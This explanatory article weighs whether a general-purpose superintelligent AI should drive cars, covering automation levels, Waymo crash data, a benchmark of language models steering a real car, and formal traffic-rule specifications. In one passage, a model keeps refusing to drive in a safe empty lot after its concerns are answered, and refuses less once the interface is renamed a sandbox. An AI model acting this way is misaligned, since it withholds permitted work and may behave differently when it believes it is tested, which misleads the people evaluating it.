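# Should a general-purpose superintelligent system ever be used for safety-critical tasks such as driving?

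## What does the question mean?

A safety-critical task is one in which a failure can kill or seriously injure people, or cause comparable damage. Running a nuclear reactor and driving are both examples. Taylor (2016), in a research agenda on machine learning, describes safety-critical systems as those where a small mistake can have catastrophic consequences in the real world. Driving fits that description because someone who looks away for two seconds at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres without seeing the road.

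Computers already do some safety-critical work. Driverless taxis, for example, run on systems built specifically for driving. Meanwhile, AI companies are building much more general systems, which can draft a contract, check a proof or write a program, and which may come to outperform people at nearly all such work. The question is whether anyone should ever give a system that general and capable a job in which its errors can kill. Driving is a convenient main example because the task is familiar and engineers have already agreed on exact terms for it.

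### Breadth and depth

A specialised, or narrow, system does one task or a few similar ones, as the chess program Stockfish does. A general-purpose system can do many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each. ChatGPT, for example, can summarise a report and then debug a program. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can handle many different tasks and are not limited to a single function or field. Its examples include systems for robotics and navigation, so the term covers more than chatbots.

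The line between specialised and general-purpose AI is sometimes blurred. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues count a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to several tasks in biology. Driving systems are easier to classify, because one that can only drive a car is specialised, however well it drives.

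How well a system drives is separate from how general it is. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate systems on both performance and generality in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one beats everybody. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance.

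Stockfish is at the top of the performance scale and the bottom of the generality scale. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) puts AlphaGo there too, describing it as superhuman at the board game Go and not competent at anything else, though Morris and colleagues rate its performance one level lower, at exceptional. The ChatGPT of 2023 had the opposite profile. It could attempt almost any written task, but Morris and colleagues rated it about equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better on most of them.

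Under these definitions, even a car that could drive itself on any road would probably count as a narrow system with exceptional or superhuman performance. Superhuman driving therefore does not by definition require a general-purpose system, and anyone who wants to use one for driving has to explain what the extra breadth is for.

A superintelligent system would be at the top of both scales, greatly outperforming the best humans in almost every field of thought. Any example has to be imaginary, such as a single program that beats the best mathematicians, lawyers and engineers at their own work. The definition may not cover driving, because "almost every field" allows for exceptions and because Morris and colleagues, like many who write on the subject, define generality using only mental tasks, not physical ones. A system could therefore meet this definition and still drive badly, at least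 until someone trained and tested it to drive.

### How the question arose

The question goes back to a 2015 conference on the future of AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) drew on the discussions there to set out a research agenda, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. In the short-term half of the agenda, which includes self-driving cars, Russell and colleagues write that systems in safety-critical situations should be verifiable when possible, meaning that engineers can show with high confidence that the systems satisfy a set of exact constraints. The long-term half covers systems that would learn with human-like breadth and surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argue that verifiable safety would become more valuable if such systems became more powerful and more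 safety-critical.

A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, follows the same plan but adds that confidence in large, complex AI systems might come more from good engineering standards than from formal verification.

In 2016, self-driving cars and very general AI systems were separate subjects, perhaps decades apart, but they have since moved closer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a clear trend from specialised systems like Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and could do nothing else, towards flexible, general ones. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading general-purpose systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in subjects from law to graduate-level science. The same systems had trouble counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space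 and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Those weaknesses would matter in driving, though systems have improved quickly since then.

One measure of that improvement is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which players have to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results for a model that OpenAI released in 2026. Astra scored 62.7% on a plain setup used for every company's models, and 99.9% on a setup that used OpenAI's own method of carrying the model's reasoning from one step to the next. On the OpenAI setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

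Working out an unfamiliar situation in a few moves is close to what a driver does at a strange junction, but the games are turn-based and deterministic. ARC Prize itself points out that the test lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and does not call Astra an AGI. As of December 2026, general-purpose systems outperform experts in many fields, but nobody has publicly shown one that is superintelligent.

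### Specification, verification and validation

A specification states what a system must and must not do, precisely enough that someone can check the system against it. For a car, "stop for pedestrians" is too vague to be a specification. A first attempt might be "whenever a person is in the lane ahead, the car stops before reaching that person."

Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. Engineers can do this by trying cases, for instance by putting a dummy in the lane a thousand times. They can also attempt formal verification, which replaces the trials with a mathematical proof. Russell and colleagues give the general form of what such a proof establishes: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Here ψ is the sentence about coming to rest, and φ is a list of facts about brakes, road and sensors. A car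 moving at speed *v*, which starts to brake after a delay *t* and then slows at a rate *a*, needs a stopping distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a car with a delay of half a second and a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared stops in about 21 metres. If φ states that the brakes always achieve this rate and that the sensors always report a person in the lane from at least 25 metres away, the proof holds for that speed.

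The pedestrian may still be harmed if φ is false or if ψ is the wrong requirement. φ could be false on ice, where the brakes might slow the car by only 1.5 metres per second squared, and the same car would then need about 71 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply there. ψ doesn't cover a child on the kerb who is about to run out, because the child is not yet "in the lane", so a car that passes at full speed meets the specification until it is too late to stop. The specification also doesn't require the car to go anywhere, so a car that stays parked meets it.

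Validation means showing that the specification captures what people need in the real world. Russell and colleagues call this "validity" and distinguish it from verification with two questions an engineer might ask, "Did I build the system right?" (verification) and "Did I build the right system?" (validity). In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, the best way to follow the order is to keep dumping and collecting the same dirt. They add that nobody can verify the specification itself, because words like "desirable" have no separate formal definition to prove anything against. Proof can help show that a system was built right, but showing that it is the right system takes human judgement and evidence from real roads.

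### Operating domains and levels of automation

Engineers can keep assumptions like φ true by limiting where and when the car may drive. An automated vehicle's operating domain (engineers say "operational design domain") is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they design it. A car that stays off icy roads does not need a proof that covers ice. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary from an engineers' association, includes the example of a vehicle that works only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

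The same document sorts driving automation into six levels, according to how the person and the system divide the work. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A car with automatic emergency braking can still be at Level 0, because the braking only intervenes momentarily. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while a person watches the road throughout. A Level 3 system does all the driving within its operating domain, but a person has to be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready, because the system brings the car to a stable stop by itself if a part fails or the car is about to leave its operating domain. A driverless taxi service within a fixed area of a city is at Level 4. A Level 5 system also needs nobody ready to take over, and it can drive on any road that a human driver could manage.

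The levels describe which parts of driving the human and the system are each supposed to do. They do not measure how safely either does them, so a Level 4 car can drive badly. They also do not depend on whether the system is specialised or general-purpose.

### Three roles for a very capable system

"Using" a superintelligent system for driving could mean several things, and the answer may depend on which one is meant. Morris and colleagues point out that greater capability makes more independence possible for AI in general, but people still choose how much to grant. People might build a very general and capable system and not let it act on its own, or let it do so only in some circumstances. For driving, it helps to distinguish three roles.

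In direct control, the system's outputs move the car. It watches the road, plans manoeuvres, steers, brakes and signals to others. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) uses the self-driving car as its example of a task where a correct answer is not enough, because the system also has to identify hazards quickly. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres during each additional second of computing. This delay matters particularly for general-purpose models, because Bengio and colleagues trace much of their recent progress to letting them work through intermediate steps before they answer. Faster hardware can shorten the delay, but taking longer to reach a better answer is still a disadvantage in traffic.

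In checked advice, the system proposes a plan, and a person or a simpler program decides whether to carry it out. Driverless cars can already use this kind of advice. SAE International's standard describes a Level 4 car that stops for an object in its lane. A person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to go ahead. The standard classes this as remote assistance rather than driving, because the car's own system still does all the steering and braking. The standard assumes a human assistant, but a general-purpose system could do the same job. The safety this adds depends on how well the check catches bad advice. If the assistant mistakes a sleeping dog for a bag and the car can't detect the error, the advice has the same effect as direct control.

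In development work, the superintelligent system helps design, train or test a smaller system, which does the driving. One method is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The large system could also write ordinary software or invent difficult situations for tests. ARC Prize observed something similar on a very small scale. When testers gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote separate programs for a single maze game, including one to navigate, one to predict the movements of patrols and one to check its predictions against what happened. Astra used these programs itself during play, whereas the driving software would have to run without the system that wrote it.

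When a large system is used to develop a smaller one that drives, it is not under time pressure, and engineers can spend months examining the smaller system before it carries anyone. The large system can still make mistakes, and if the engineers miss a flaw it introduced into the driving software, every car in the fleet will have that flaw.

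## What would a superintelligent driver add to specialised ones?

A superintelligent driver seems like it could improve enormously on human drivers, but specialised self-driving cars have already achieved much of that improvement where they operate. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless (Level 4) taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

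### The record of specialised cars

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It is the most detailed independent comparison, and it comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that car insurers fund.

Their main difficulty was that companies and people report different crashes. During those years, federal regulators required companies to report almost any contact involving an automated car, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report only injuries and damage above a threshold, typically $1,000, and many don't report even those. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of the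 study, around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Comparing raw totals would therefore make automated cars look much worse than they are.

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal records from all companies and removed the duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They dropped 239 that took place off public roads, were not really crashes or happened while a person was driving, and two more with no usable description. For each of the other 736, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they did not. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Waymo cars were involved in 89 of these 159 crashes, and in 64 of the 89 the car had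 no human driver.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Neither rate includes motorways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human driver.

Waymo's estimated crash rate depends heavily on the judgement about what a reasonable person would report. Counting only the "yes" cases would leave 25 driverless crashes, or 0.5 per million miles. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents in the sample would give about 7.4 per million, well above the human figure, but that would compare scratched bumpers with crashes serious enough for a police report. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement in the federal records and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of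 the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, so their judgements at least roughly match what people did. Studies using other methods, such as insurance claims, have also found lower crash rates for Waymo.

The results differ considerably between cities:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans |
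|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is based on only two Waymo crashes, compared with about 1.9 expected for human drivers over the same distance. With one fewer crash, the result would have been "48% lower" instead of "3% higher". San Francisco has enough crashes to suggest that Waymo's advantage really is smaller there, although the human figure also covers Oakland and other places where Waymo did not drive. The mix of cities does not explain the overall result. If human drivers had driven Waymo's miles in each city and crashed at that city's human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

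Waymo's advantage was larger for crashes that injured someone. It had 14 of these, or 0.28 per million miles, which is 81% below the human rate of 1.49. For another seven crashes, the reports don't record whether anyone was hurt, but counting all seven as injury crashes would still leave a reduction of about 72%. Part of the advantage arises because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. None of the crashes was fatal, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so 50 million miles are too few to compare deaths.

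Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than people does not make a car "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. The results also apply only to Waymo. Its former competitor Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that met the same criteria, but outsiders cannot calculate its crash rate because Cruise did not publish its mileage in enough detail.

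Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the distance. The company reports 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). It puts the reduction at 82% for injury crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026) and 95% for the most serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

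If 841 fewer injury crashes is an 82% reduction, Waymo expected about 1,026 from human drivers and its own cars had about 185. That is 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles, both around two and a half times the IIHS rates. The human rate is probably higher because Waymo's researchers usually add an estimate of unreported crashes. The two methods still give nearly the same reduction, 82% and 81%, which is some reason to trust it.

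The safety results also call for caution, partly because Waymo supplies the mileage and chooses the comparison. Loupia considers the results promising but says the method needs some qualification. IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Averages also don't show whether the car did well in any particular crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating one in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

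*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 and finds that nearly half of Waymo's miles there carry no passenger. If a taxi drives two miles for every mile it carries someone, a crash rate 82% lower per mile is only 64% lower per mile of useful travel. Human taxi drivers also travel empty, so this correction matters mainly when a robotaxi replaces someone's own car.

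### Does driving need general intelligence?

One argument for a general-purpose driver is that it could handle rare situations, known as the long tail. Dead traffic lights, a sofa on the motorway and a farmer waving cars around a loose cow are each rare, but a large fleet meets something of the kind every day. People often cope by using knowledge that has nothing to do with driving. They know that a power cut probably affects the next junction too, and that the farmer wants to protect the cow. Engineers cannot list every such situation in advance, so, the argument goes, a car that can handle all of them needs a similarly broad understanding. If this is right, Level 5 driving requires a general-purpose system, and a specialised one will always have gaps. IIHS notes that no Level 5 vehicle exists yet.

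Several failures of specialised cars seem to reflect a lack of general understanding. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but almost any human driver would have realised that someone might be under the car. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month.

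A power cut in the same city in December 2025 darkened traffic lights over a large area, and many Waymo cars stopped at or near them, some blocking traffic. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that so many requests came in at once that the answers were late. Requesting help is a good response when one car cannot resolve a situation, but remote workers cannot keep up when a single event affects hundreds of cars.

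A broader system might have worked out after two or three dark traffic lights that the power was off, and stopped sending requests. A much simpler remedy is to tell the cars about power cuts, which Waymo said it would do. That fixes one gap after it has caused trouble and leaves the next one to be discovered. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each gap does before it is fixed, and a traffic jam is much less serious than a car running over a pedestrian.

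Other failures are weak evidence that driving needs general intelligence. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo cars passing while the buses had stopped for children. The school district reported further violations after a software update, and Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. American learner drivers know the rule about school buses, and engineers can write it in a sentence. The cars were more likely to have failed at recognising the situation or applying the rule than at understanding why the rule exists, so a system that could explain the rule might still make the same mistake.

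Flooded roads are a harder case, because a camera can't show how deep the water is. People look for indirect signs, such as a kerb that has disappeared or a stalled car further on, and they know how much it rained last night. A specialised system can learn some of these signs, but a general-purpose one would have more knowledge to use. But people who know all this still drive into floods, so understanding the danger does not guarantee good judgement.

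The usual reply is that a restricted service works without general intelligence. Engineers choose the operating domain, and the car stops or asks for help when it meets something strange. Waymo's record already includes the rare situations its cars have met, and it is still much better than that of human drivers. This is good evidence for driverless taxis in selected cities, but much weaker evidence for driving on mountain roads in winter, which the operating domain excludes.

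The service also relies on some general intelligence, which people provide remotely. They are a general-purpose component whose advice is checked. Their role suggests that driving occasionally requires broad understanding, but only at the level of an ordinary person and usually for a few seconds at a time. The argument from rare situations therefore supports generality, but it gives no obvious reason why a driver should outperform the best lawyers and mathematicians.

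### A general-purpose model drives a car

In September 2026, the engineers Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler tested whether existing general-purpose models could drive a real car. They believe their benchmark, *DrivingBench* (2026), is the first in which such models control the car directly. Earlier projects either trained a language model specifically for driving or used one to guide conventional driving software. In DriveVLM, for example, the model proposed a rough path that a conventional planning program then refined.

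The car was a 2022 Toyota Corolla with a small computer on the windscreen that could operate the steering, accelerator and brakes. A model could check the camera images and the car's speed and steering, order a movement, or brake. Each movement order gave a direction, a steering angle as a percentage of the maximum, a speed between 0.5 and 3.5 metres per second, and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. An existing driver-assistance program, openpilot, carried out each order. The car kept following the current order while the model generated the next one, and braked if the order ran out.

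In an earlier version of the test, models drew a path for the car to follow, but the car kept moving while they planned. During one trial it travelled 2.4 metres in that time, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car was no longer where the path began. Ramabadran and colleagues chose to make the delay visible by putting a time on every response, so that coping with it became part of the test.

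The course was a 127-metre lane of cones in an empty parking lot, with one left turn and two right turns, ending in a parking area marked with blue cones. Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a sixteen-year-old could drive it in well under a minute. Each model had up to three attempts within a single conversation, and after each failure they asked it to reflect on what had gone wrong. They measured progress by how far the car got along the middle of the course while staying within 4 metres of that line. A person sat in the car throughout, ready to brake.

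They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and xAI's Grok 4.6. On the project's website, Ramabadran and colleagues list all 11 attempts, with the progress along the course and the total distance the car travelled:

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% (67.3 m) | 100% (134.7 m) | Not needed |
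| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% (17.5 m) | 10% (27.3 m) | 45% (73.7 m) |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% (14.4 m) | 11% (22.6 m) | 10% (22.2 m) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% (15.0 m) | 6% (15.6 m) | 6% (17.1 m) |

Eight of the attempts ended at the first turn. Models misjudged which side of a row of cones the lane was on, or acted on an outdated image. When asked to reflect, Grok and Sol diagnosed their mistakes accurately, but they then drove much as before.

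Astra learned from its failed first attempt. *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, compares its two runs. On the first, the car completed the opening turn but then drifted left towards the cones and some plants, and the safety driver stepped in after 78 seconds. Astra concluded that it had assumed too early that the car was straight and had then sped up to 1.5 metres per second, leaving too little room to correct. On the second run, it never exceeded 0.8 metres per second, and 20 of its 24 commands were for full steering. It reached the finish area after 4 minutes 44 seconds and ended the run at 5 minutes 22 seconds.

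That is an average of about 1.5 km/h, less than a third of walking pace. The successful attempt cost $7.74 in computing at list prices, or about $57 per kilometre. Astra gave an order roughly every 13 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 190 metres in that time. To drive in a city, Astra would have to react many times faster without losing accuracy.

Astra still learned remarkably quickly. It was probably never trained to drive a car, yet it used a few images to work out how this one responded and corrected its approach after a single failure. Specialised systems normally need huge amounts of driving data. According to the argument from rare situations, a driver needs to learn unfamiliar tasks this quickly. Astra showed this ability only in learning to control the car, though, and nothing unusual happened on the course.

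The test is very weak evidence of safety, because each model had only one conversation, with no traffic or pedestrians and with cameras that could not see the sides or rear of the car. Ramabadran, one of the engineers, told Gault (2026), in *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla*, that the aim was never to show that plugging ChatGPT into a car is practical.

Astra also often refused to drive during the early trials, citing safety. According to 钛媒体, it sometimes refused even after the engineers explained that the lot was empty, the speed was limited and a safety driver was present. Astra refused much less often after the engineers renamed its connection to the car "DrivingBench Sandbox". They do not know whether it took the name as a sign that it was in a test or simply responded to the wording. In a separate experiment with a robot arm, the same model refused only 2 of 100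 harmful instructions. Refusing to drive without adequate testing is arguably good judgement, but a passenger would want that decision to depend on the road, not on what the software connection is called.

### An objection from the industry

Lou Tiancheng, co-founder and chief technology officer of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, thinks general-purpose models are the wrong starting point. 母 (2026), in *科技观察｜通用AI席卷千行百业，为何自动驾驶是个例外*, reports the objections he raised when the company presented its third-quarter 2026 results.

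Broad initial training gives a model something like human common sense but does not stop it from making things up in rare situations. A chatbot user who gets a bad answer can ask again, but a bad decision by a car on a public road can't be undone. Lou says more than 90% of the engineering work for a Level 4 car comes in the later stage of training, when Pony.ai's driving software practises in simulation and engineers correct the simulation with data from real cars. If that is right, a general-purpose model would start with less than a tenth of the work done, and a demonstration of a few minutes would reveal little about the rest.

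Lou also argues that controlling a car through language is slow and loses information, since people don't put each glance and turn of the wheel into words before they act. DrivingBench supports the point about speed. But the objection applies to the models of 2026, not to every general-purpose system, since a future one could have a fast channel for driving and a slow one for reasoning, much as people seem to.

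Pony.ai has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Lou was speaking to investors, who would value the company less if a competitor could license a general-purpose model and offer the same service. Lou also said in the presentation that no competitor could copy Pony.ai's training system through distillation, and that Pony.ai's software could expand over tens of thousands of square kilometres without collecting new data. Both claims help the company and are hard for outsiders to check. If the second is true, a superintelligent driver has less to add, because specialised software can already move to new places easily.

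### How much is left to gain?

On Waymo's figures, its specialised cars would have about 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars therefore prevents about 82 crashes, or about one every 320,000 miles. Replacing Waymo's cars with perfect drivers could prevent at most the other 18, or one every 1.5 million miles. For every 100 serious-injury crashes that human drivers would have, perfect drivers could prevent at most 5 more than Waymo's cars do.

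Even a perfect driver could not prevent all 18, because other people cause many of them. The IIHS data give a rough idea of how many. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 driverless crashes and possibly in 5 more. In 28 of the 64, the car was standing still. If these proportions also hold for injury crashes, the possible gain depends on what a better driver could do about other people's mistakes:

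| What a perfect driver could prevent | Further injury crashes prevented, per 100 that human drivers would have had |
|---|---|
| Every remaining crash | 18 |
| All except those in which the car was standing still | 10 |
| Only those to which the car was, or may have been, the main contributor | 3 |
| Only those to which the car was clearly the main contributor | 1 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. Good drivers avoid some crashes that would have been somebody else's fault, for example by braking early enough for the car behind to react. Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven ones, which may reflect this, although with only 13 such crashes the difference could be chance.

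These figures also give an upper limit on the new risk a superintelligent driver could add before it did more harm than good. Over Waymo's entire 271 million miles, a perfect driver would have prevented at most about 185 injury crashes. A single fault shared by the whole fleet could cancel that benefit by causing as many crashes in one afternoon.

The calculation changes where specialised cars don't operate. Let *s* be the share of injury crashes that specialised cars avoid, and *c* the share of human crashes that happen in places where specialised cars could take over. A perfect driver that could go anywhere would then prevent an additional share of

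(1 − *s*)*c* + (1 − *c*)

of all human injury crashes. The first part is the gain from driving better than specialised cars do, and the second is the gain from driving where they can't. With *s* = 0.82 and *c* = 1, the total is 18%. If specialised cars could cover only half of the crashes, it would be 59%, and 50 of those percentage points would come from new places. The best argument for a superintelligent driver is therefore that it could go to more places, and its greater skill on the streets of Phoenix matters much less.

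Nobody knows the real value of *c*. During the IIHS study, human drivers in the four areas drove about 4,400 miles for every driverless Waymo mile, but that ratio reflects the size of the fleet more than the limits of the technology. Those limits are also changing. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the study, but motorways do not seem to require a superintelligent driver.

### The cost of waiting

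People go on dying in road crashes while safer automated cars are delayed. The World Health Organization estimates that crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year, more than 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, compared introducing automated cars in the United States once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Earlier introduction saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and in some the difference reached hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

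Whether this reasoning supports putting more capable AI on the road as soon as possible, as people sometimes argue, depends on what would be driving otherwise. If the alternative is a human driver, each year of delay means many injury crashes that could have been prevented. Where specialised cars already avoid 82% of injury crashes, a better system could prevent at most the other 18%. In those places, Kalra and Groves's argument favours using the specialised cars now instead of waiting for a superintelligent one.

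An early start can also set automated driving back if the public reacts badly. Teoh and colleagues point out that two crashes, the one involving Cruise and one in 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. If a superintelligent driver killed someone and nobody could explain why, regulators might well take specialised cars off the road too.

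Delay matters most where specialised cars don't operate, including most of the countries where road deaths are concentrated. Greater intelligence would help with some obstacles there, such as unmarked roads, unfamiliar local habits and a shortage of driving data. It would help less with the price of the car and its sensors, poor brakes or missing pavements. Many of those killed are pedestrians and motorcyclists, and a safer car would protect them only from the car it replaced.

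Some driving jobs also involve more than driving. A taxi driver may notice that a passenger is having a stroke and head for a hospital, and an ambulance driver may help to carry the patient. A general-purpose system could notice the stroke by talking to the passenger, and then change the destination, without controlling the steering.

Many of the potential gains don't require a superintelligent system to control the car. It could help engineers adapt specialised software to Lagos or to snow, and it could have given checked advice to hundreds of stranded cars at once during the San Francisco power cut. Direct control would add more only where the specialised car cannot cope, advice cannot reach it in time, and stopping is dangerous, as it might be for a family escaping a wildfire on a road with no phone signal.

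## Can anyone write down what safe driving is?

Every learner driver understands "drive safely", but engineers cannot check a car against that instruction. Suppose a van has broken down in a narrow street with a solid line along the middle. The basic rule forbids crossing the line, yet most drivers would wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and go round the van. A car that followed the rule strictly would wait until somebody towed the van away. A specification has to allow this exception without letting cars cross solid lines whenever it is convenient.

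### Turning traffic rules into logic

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to put traffic law into a form that software can check. In one framework, the ban on crossing a solid line is a base rule with a layer of exceptions, including one for passing a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". Engineers then have to define caution, for instance by how much clear road the car needs and how fast it may go.

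Many driving rules contain imprecise words. German law requires a "sufficient distance" from the car in front, and the researchers who formalised this rule based their number on court rulings and standard formulas, such as half the speedometer reading in metres. Another group allowed 5% above the speed limit, to match how the police enforce it. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* says that explicit rules, such as speed limits and stop signs, are easy for an automated car, and that the hard part is implicit rules, such as driving to suit the conditions. Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests that explicit rules can be hard too.

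Rules also conflict. One question in *DriveCombo* (2026), a test of reasoning about traffic rules, is whether a car should keep traffic flowing or pull over for an ambulance. The law resolves that conflict, but it often doesn't resolve others. At a four-way stop, edging forward too early can be a violation, but a car that never edges forward may wait indefinitely while others go first. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translates parts of Britain's Highway Code into logic, allows for excusable breaches that carry no penalty. Most such projects cover only a few kinds of road, and Manas and colleagues call encoding even one jurisdiction's full traffic code "daunting".

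One way to handle conflicts is to rank the rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how they did this at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for example, could count the seconds the car spends above the limit. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind a double line, the car crosses the line to avoid an obstacle.

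Censi and colleagues then change the example so that crossing the line would mean hitting an oncoming car. They put avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault ahead of avoiding other collisions, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Taken alone, that ranking would also make the car hit a pedestrian who had stepped out illegally if the only alternative was hitting an oncoming car with nobody in it. Ranking collisions by injuries would make it hit the empty car instead. The method requires a choice between the two rankings, and Censi and colleagues would ideally leave such choices to national regulation after public debate.

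### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The most developed formal attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for a car that never causes a crash and makes up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They don't require it to avoid every crash, because no car can guarantee that. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on all sides, cannot escape if one of them swerves into it.

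RSS is an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, the worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car must therefore keep a distance of at least

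*d* = *v_r*·*ρ* + ½·*a*·*ρ*² + (*v_r* + *ρ*·*a*)²/(2·*b_min*) − *v_f*²/(2·*b_max*)

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v_r* | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| *v_f* | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| *ρ* | Time the rear car takes to respond | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Most that the rear car accelerates during that time | 2 m/s² |
| *b_min* | Least that the rear car brakes afterwards | 4 m/s² |
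| *b_max* | Most that the front car brakes | 8 m/s² |

In this example, both cars are travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s). While the rear car responds, it covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop, and the front car needs 25 metres. The minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. That is close to the two-second gap that many drivers learn, and to the 36 metres that the German rule of thumb gives.

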